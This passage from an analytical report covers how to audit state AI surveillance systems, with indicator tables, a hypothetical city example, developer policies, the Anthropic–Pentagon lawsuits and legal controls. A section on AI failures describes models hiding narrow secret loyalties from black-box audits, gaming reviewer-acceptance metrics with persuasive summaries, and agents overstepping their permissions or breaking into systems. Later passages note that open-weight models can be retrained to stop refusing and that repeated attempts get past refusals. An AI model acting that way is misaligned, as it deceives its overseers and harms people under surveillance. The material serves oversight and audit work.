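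| Direct links to detention or force | What can happen to someone before anybody checks | Trace every step from alert to action and mark the automatic ones | Keep a person to press the button but give her no time to refuse |
| Staff whose consent the state no longer needs | How many people can still stop an action | Count who can refuse and how often they did so last year | Add people who always sign |
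| Retention | How far back the state can search | Plant test records and look for them after the deadline | Delete pictures but keep the face vectors |
| Share of the population covered | How many people the system reaches | Estimate the share of residents it records in a typical week | Leave out cameras that belong to private companies |
| Uses beyond the stated purpose | Function creep | Compare a sample of searches with the purpose announced at launch | Announce a purpose as broad as "public safety" |
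| Threshold changes around protests | Whether police search protesters more aggressively | Compare dated settings with a calendar of protests | Keep the threshold but lengthen the watchlist |
| Quality of search logs | Whether an auditor could detect abuse | Trace random searches to case files | Enter a standard phrase or an unrelated case number |
| Time per human review and share of outputs overruled | Whether reviewers catch mistakes | Time the reviews and insert cases known to be wrong | Leave files open on the screen to make reviews look longer |
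| Errors by group | Who suffers from the mistakes | Compare false alerts per 100,000 people scanned in each group | Add mistakes in other groups until the rates match |
| Successful appeals | Whether people can correct mistakes | Ask flagged people whether they knew, appealed and won | Tell fewer people that the system flagged them |

Several indicators need more than a simple count. The number of cameras is a poor measure of coverage, because ten cameras in a central station may record more residents than a thousand on an industrial estate. A retention limit also offers little protection if the police are exempt. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data limits how long organisations may keep such data, but Sania and colleagues report that it exempts law enforcement and intelligence work.

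The purpose announced at launch is the best baseline for detecting function creep. Moscow's authorities presented Sfera as a way to make metro payments easier, and police later used it to detain protesters. An auditor who examined only the payment system's accuracy would have missed this change.

An auditor checking for threshold changes needs the date of every change in settings. Suppose a 60-day period includes six protest days, and police lower the threshold on six days, five of which are protest days. If they had chosen the days at random, the chance of picking at least five protest days would be about one in 150,000. Police might have had a lawful reason, such as a threat of violence, but they should have to explain it.

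The same threshold can also produce more alerts after a software update, because the new version may score the same pair of faces differently. Auditors can detect this by running a fixed set of test photographs through the system before and after each update.

The share of alerts that human reviewers overrule is useful only if auditors also know how often the system is wrong. If 10 percent of alerts are wrong and reviewers overrule 1 percent, they miss at least nine in ten mistakes. If only 1 percent are wrong, the same overrule rate could mean they catch every mistake. Auditors can secretly add 100 false cases to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. They should use simulated files so that a missed test case cannot lead to a real person's arrest.

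Search logs are easier to sample. An auditor can choose 200 searches at random and check whether a case file existed before each one. If all 200 had one, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of all searches lacked one. She also needs to read some of the files, since an officer can enter a real case number for an unrelated search.

An accurate system produces few false alerts, so differences between groups take longer to establish. If two groups are the same size and one has twice the rate of false alerts, an auditor needs about 70 false alerts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten false alerts a year, as in London, collecting that many would take seven years. Tests with volunteers can give an answer sooner, but the volunteers may not resemble the people the cameras scan. Equal error rates would not justify a system built to target a minority,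 such as the "Uyghur detection" software in Xinjiang that Sania and colleagues describe.

A small number of successful appeals may mean that the system rarely makes mistakes or that people cannot challenge it. Suppose police wrongly stop 1,000 people, tell 50 of them why, and receive appeals from 25. If ten appeals succeed, the official figures include only ten of the 1,000 mistakes.

### When the AI itself fails

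These indicators mostly measure how officials use AI, but a model can also act against the officials who run it. For instance, a model with a secret loyalty could overlook certain officials when it screens for disloyalty.

Auditors could check whether a model protects particular people by giving it pairs of files that differ only in the person's name or connections. But if the model protects only one person among ten million, a test of 10,000 random names has a one in 1,000 chance of including that person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models that researchers built with narrow loyalties, and five methods for detecting such loyalties without examining a model's internals.

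Someone could also tamper with a model after it passes an audit. Auditors can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one number in the model. They compare the hash of the model in use with the hash of the model they tested. This comparison does not reveal changes to the watchlist or threshold, so auditors also need records of those.

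An AI can game a metric without tampering. If an agency rewards a model whenever reviewers accept its alerts, the model may learn to write convincing summaries instead of making fewer mistakes. The share of overruled alerts would fall while innocent people remained on the list. Inserting false cases also helps here, provided the model writes the summaries for them and cannot tell they are tests.

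AI agents pose a further problem because they can act as well as advise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In a surveillance system, an agent looking for a missing girl might open her classmates' medical records without permission. An agency can limit each agent to the records its task requires and count its attempts to open others. A count of zero is reassuring only if the agent's permissions actually restrict which records it can open.

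Fixing these failures makes AI more reliable for whoever controls it, which could make repression more effective. A loyal model that nobody has tampered with will still help a police chief find peaceful opponents if he asks and it has no rule against it. AI safety researchers therefore need to check both whether a system obeys its operators and what they can order it to do.

### One city at two dates

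A hypothetical example shows how the indicators work together. A city of one million people introduces face recognition in 2027 to find people wanted for violent crimes, and auditors examine the system again in 2029. They score each indicator 0 if there is an effective limit, 1 if the limit is weak, and 2 if there is no effective limit.

| Indicator | 2027 | 2029 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases linked | Custody photographs and missing people | Also identity cards, benefits, metro payments and phone locations | 0 → 2 |
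| Links to detention or force | An officer decides whether to stop someone | A confirmed match locks the metro gates | 0 → 2 |
| People who must agree to a stop | 3 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Retention of faces that match nobody | 1 day | 90 days | 0 → 1 |
| Residents scanned in a week | 30% | 45% | 1 → 1 |
| Uses | Violent crime | Also unpaid fines | 0 → 1 |
| Threshold | The same every day | Lower on 5 of 6 protest days | 0 → 2 |
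| Searches with a valid case file | 60% | 95% | 1 → 0 |
| Human review | 90 seconds, 20% overruled | 12 seconds, 1% overruled | 0 → 2 |
| False alerts, minority compared with majority | 4 times as frequent | 1.5 times as frequent | 2 → 1 |
| Successful appeals | 30 of 120 | 2 of 4 | 0 → 2 |
| Total | | | 4 → 15 |

The mayor could truthfully say that the system treats minorities more equally and that officers keep better records. Suppose the auditors also find that the share of false alerts has fallen from 20 to 15 percent. The city has improved if accuracy is the only measure.

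The number of alerts has risen from 2,000 to 20,000 a year. In 2027, 400 alerts were wrong and reviewers overruled 400, so they may have caught every mistake. In 2029, 3,000 alerts are wrong and reviewers overrule only 200. Even if all 200 overruled alerts are wrong, the gates still wrongly trap 2,800 people. Only four people appeal, because the city no longer tells people why the gates closed.

The automatic gates and the sharp drop in overruling are together the most alarming changes, because almost nobody now stops a mistake before it affects someone. Lowering the threshold on protest days should also lead to an immediate inspection, regardless of the other scores. The increase in coverage from 30 to 45 percent is less worrying by itself, because it could come from one new camera at a busy station.

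A total score is useful for noticing change but a poor basis for approving a system. Points gained for better search logs would partly offset points lost for gates that lock on innocent people, even though better logs cannot make up for that harm. Auditors should therefore set a separate limit for each serious risk before the system starts.

### Which indicators warn first

Links between databases rank first because agencies usually have to sign agreements and connect computers before officers can search the combined data. Engineers must also build a connection to the metro gates before the gates can lock automatically. Both changes may appear in contracts months before they affect anyone. Staffing plans and retention rules can also give early notice, for example when a police force abolishes the post of the officer who approves stops.

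Coverage and new uses become clearer as the system spreads. Threshold changes may give only a few hours' warning before a protest, and auditors can judge search logs and human review only after officers have used the system for some time. Errors by group and successful appeals appear last because they usually depend on mistakes that have already affected people. Appeals may take months, so they are better for correcting harm than predicting it.

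Early indicators also produce more false alarms. Suppose five of 100 deployments later become tools of repression. If all five link more databases beforehand, but so do 40 of the harmless ones, only five of the 45 warnings (11 percent) are correct. If overruling collapses in four of the five and in five of the harmless ones, four of the nine warnings (44 percent) are correct. Linking more databases is therefore a good reason to inspect a system, but a collapse in overruling is a stronger reason to suspend it.

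This order follows from how the systems work, but nobody has tested it against a large set of past deployments. Researchers could test it by dating each change in systems such as Sfera and Xinjiang's platform, then checking which changes came before the detentions. They would also need to include deployments that never led to repression, to measure how often each indicator gives a false alarm.

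## Who can see these deployments, and who can limit them?

Checking most of the indicators in the previous section requires access to contracts, settings or logs, and the agency that runs a system usually controls all three. AI companies, courts, lawmakers and journalists each see only part of a deployment, and few of them can both see it and stop it. A journalist with a leaked file may know more about a police database than the company that supplied the software, but only the company can end the contract.

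### What AI developers forbid

AI companies can refuse customers and set conditions for those they accept. The table compares four companies' rules on surveillance, based on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November; Anthropic's *Usage policy update*; the December 2024 version of Google's policy; and the licence terms for Meta's Llama models.

| Company | Main limits on surveillance | Room for exceptions |
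|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No live biometric identification in public places, face databases without consent, social scoring, or crime prediction from profiling alone | Police and intelligence agencies need approval, and OpenAI can exempt a particular partner from certain rules |
| Anthropic | Restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring | Separate terms for some government customers |
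| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | Allowed where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |
| Meta (Llama) | No collecting or inferring private information about people without the right to do so | American national security agencies may use the models |

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026) applies the company's rules to AI agents and tells customers not to use agents for surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reports that American law enforcement agencies have felt stifled by the company's limits. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, and its principles now refer more generally to international law and human rights.

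These policies don't cover most of the camera systems that police use. London's police have used face-recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, and Flock runs its own network, so OpenAI's ban on live identification applies to neither. The policies matter more for tasks suited to language models, such as summarising messages or combining files about one person.

### What OpenAI's investigators found

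OpenAI can see how people use its service, and it publishes reports on some of the abuse it finds. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts the company banned because their users appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool.

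Other users asked who funded a critic's account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse videos and send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it.

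OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had run the campaign anyway. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers. They also described tactics such as forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics.

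Unlike the product descriptions and capability tests in earlier sections, this is direct evidence that a police body used language models against critics. It comes from one user's reports, and an official may exaggerate to superiors, but OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics.

OpenAI learned of the operation only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. When the company bans an account, it also can no longer see what the user does next. OpenAI calls its 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". All these cases involve China, which may partly reflect where its investigators looked.

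### Models on a government's own machines

The police in the February case could continue without ChatGPT partly because they had other models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The developer doesn't receive the prompts, can't close an account and can't recall the copies. Meta's licence forbids some surveillance, but Meta would have to learn of a violation from somebody else. Users can also retrain the model, often cheaply, so it stops refusing requests.

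A developer can also be unable to see how an unpublished model is used. Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a version of its model Claude, for national security customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, software in Claude Gov records how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic can't read these scores or directly see how the military uses the model. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

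### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Those contractual limits led to two lawsuits. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

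That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two separate laws.

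Anthropic argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but that a vendor of critical software creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

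Much of the disagreement depends on what "lawful" covers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has claimed that agencies may buy Americans' location data without a warrant. If that is correct, analysing the data with Claude could be lawful and still be what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied one of the two laws. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and officials had kept seeking a contract with the company they portrayed as a saboteur. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the decision; EFF is a digital-rights group that had filed briefs in the case. But Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

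The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. The majority also found that the dispute over contract terms had prompted the order, rather than Anthropic's public advocacy.

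Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The Department of War feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

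On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the decision still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation remains in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

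Neither court decided whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal. A complete victory for Anthropic would protect a company that refuses such work from punishment, but it would not stop the government from giving the work to someone else.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline, and has published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but a clause added on 2 March bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance that uses data bought from companies. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models.

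OpenAI argues that its terms are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because it runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters on them, and has security-cleared staff involved. It can also end the contract if the department breaks it. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem as Anthropic. OpenAI says that it doesn't know why Anthropic failed to reach a deal, and that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

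The wording leaves several gaps. The word "intentionally" may leave out Americans whose data officials collect while looking for someone else. A single search for everyone who attended a union meeting may not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" if those words mean watching people over time. The clause begins "consistent with applicable laws", and EFF objects that the government's reading of those laws leaves room for surveillance. OpenAI believes later changes in the law would not weaken the limits, because the contract refers to the law as it stands today. But in the published extracts, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that shows which version applies.

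OpenAI's ability to check these deployments is also uncertain. In its later principles for national security work, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The principles describe mass domestic surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so a programme with legal authority and a few rules might fall outside the definition. The principles separately rule out retaliation against people for exercising their rights.

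### Should models refuse?

A company that can't see how a customer uses its model could still train the model to refuse certain tasks, as some soldiers and officials did in Leipzig and Moscow. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that developers train AI not to assist in them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described human rights and human control as principles that shape its models' responses.

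The model then has to judge what is legitimate. Anthropic's document suggests considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can hold them to account, and whether they rely on secrecy. These tests work well for a plan to cancel an election but badly for a request to match 400 faces against a register, because that request looks the same whether the faces belong to missing children or protesters.

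Critics can also ask why a private company's training should override an elected government. OpenAI itself writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". Supporters can answer that the rule should cover only extreme cases, much as soldiers must refuse clearly criminal orders. But a narrower rule does less to limit ordinary surveillance, which usually consists of many small tasks that seem harmless.

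A model's refusals also differ from people's. If a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting help at least once. A soldier would remember the earlier attempts and could warn others. Soldiers also disagree with one another, but thousands of copies of one model will tend to respond alike, so a flaw in its training could remove every refusal at once.

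The appeals court's ruling treats training that could limit military operations as grounds for excluding a supplier, which gives developers a reason not to build refusals into their models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warn the ruling will discourage developers from adding safeguards.

A state can also train its own model or retrain an open-weight one. Refusal did not prevent the campaign against Japan's prime minister. Refusal would matter most if a government depended on a few developers for capabilities it couldn't get elsewhere.

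### The European Union's ban

Laws can bind the agency that uses a system, whoever supplied it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. In practice, this mainly means cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Act allows three exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
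- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must first pass a law that permits these uses. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. In London, senior police officers approve deployments, which would probably not meet these conditions.

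Article 5 also bans social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and predicting crime from profiling alone. It does not ban searching old recordings, which other parts of the Act allow under looser conditions. The Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so whether the ban applies can depend on how a system is classified.

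Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public bodies can be fined, so a police force may face no fine.

Regulators had announced no fines under Article 5 by the end of 2025, and several countries had missed the August deadline for appointing enforcement authorities. An early test came in Hungary, where parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let the government ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and was far less serious than the crimes the Act lists. The legal dispute was partly about whether comparing still pictures with a register counted as "real-time", a term that under the Act includes short delays, to prevent evasion.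 The European Commission said it was examining the law, but the Budapest march took place in June before any ruling. A huge crowd attended, and the police later said they would not pursue participants.

### American state and city laws

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. States and cities have set their own limits, which vary widely.

| Place and year | Rule |
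|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Companies need consent to collect face data, but government agencies are exempt |
| San Francisco, 2019 | City agencies may not use face recognition |
| Washington State, 2020 | Live identification generally requires a warrant or an emergency |
| Maine, 2021 | Most government use is illegal, with exceptions for serious crimes |

Police can easily get around local limits when neighbouring forces or private networks have the technology. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other forces to run face searches that their own cities prohibited. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, despite a city law restricting such use. A rule that also bans police from requesting or accepting results from others would close part of this gap, but someone would still have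 to check the requests.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict sales abroad. In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List because of repression in Xinjiang, so American companies need a licence to supply them. The 28 included police bodies in Xinjiang, the camera maker Hikvision, and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. The EU has required licences for some surveillance exports since 2021, and exporters must tell the authorities if they know that a product outside the licensing rules may be used for internal repression.

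Such rules came too late to keep American technology out of China's surveillance system. Kang found that companies including IBM and Dell had helped to build it. The rules also have little effect on countries that buy from China. Hikvision doesn't need an American licence to sell a third country a camera with no American parts. The EU's AI Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that police in the EU may not use.

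Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the terms several times. These limits can slow the training of the most capable models, but surveillance needs much less computing power than that training does. If one chip running a small model can process 5,000 tokens a second, about 500 chips could process the 213 billion tokens a day in the earlier example. A government could probably obtain that many even under strict controls.

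### How outsiders find out

Governments have to tell suppliers what to build, and outsiders can sometimes read the tender documents. In 2021 the research company IPVM found a tender from China's Henan province for a system that would use 3,000 face-recognition cameras to follow journalists, foreign students and others, and would sort the journalists into red, yellow and green groups. Reuters published the details and named the winning bidder, but could not establish whether the system was running. Procurement records can give early warning of a system, but they are poor evidence that it is in use, and a government can stop publishing them.

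Leaks can show how a system is used after it is bought. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporting prompted Microsoft to review its business records, and in September it cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

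Lawsuits can force governments and companies to reveal facts under oath. The California case made public the emails between Amodei and the Pentagon, and established that Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. But courts examine only the questions the parties raise, often long after the events, and judges may keep evidence secret for national security reasons.

An auditor with legal powers can examine a system while it is running. In August 2025, an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had given US border officials access to the state's number-plate data, in violation of state law. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. As in Amsterdam, officials could change the system because they had access to its records and a rule to judge it by. Flock's cameras also operate elsewhere, but in a state without such a law, an auditor who found the same searches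 would have no violation to report.
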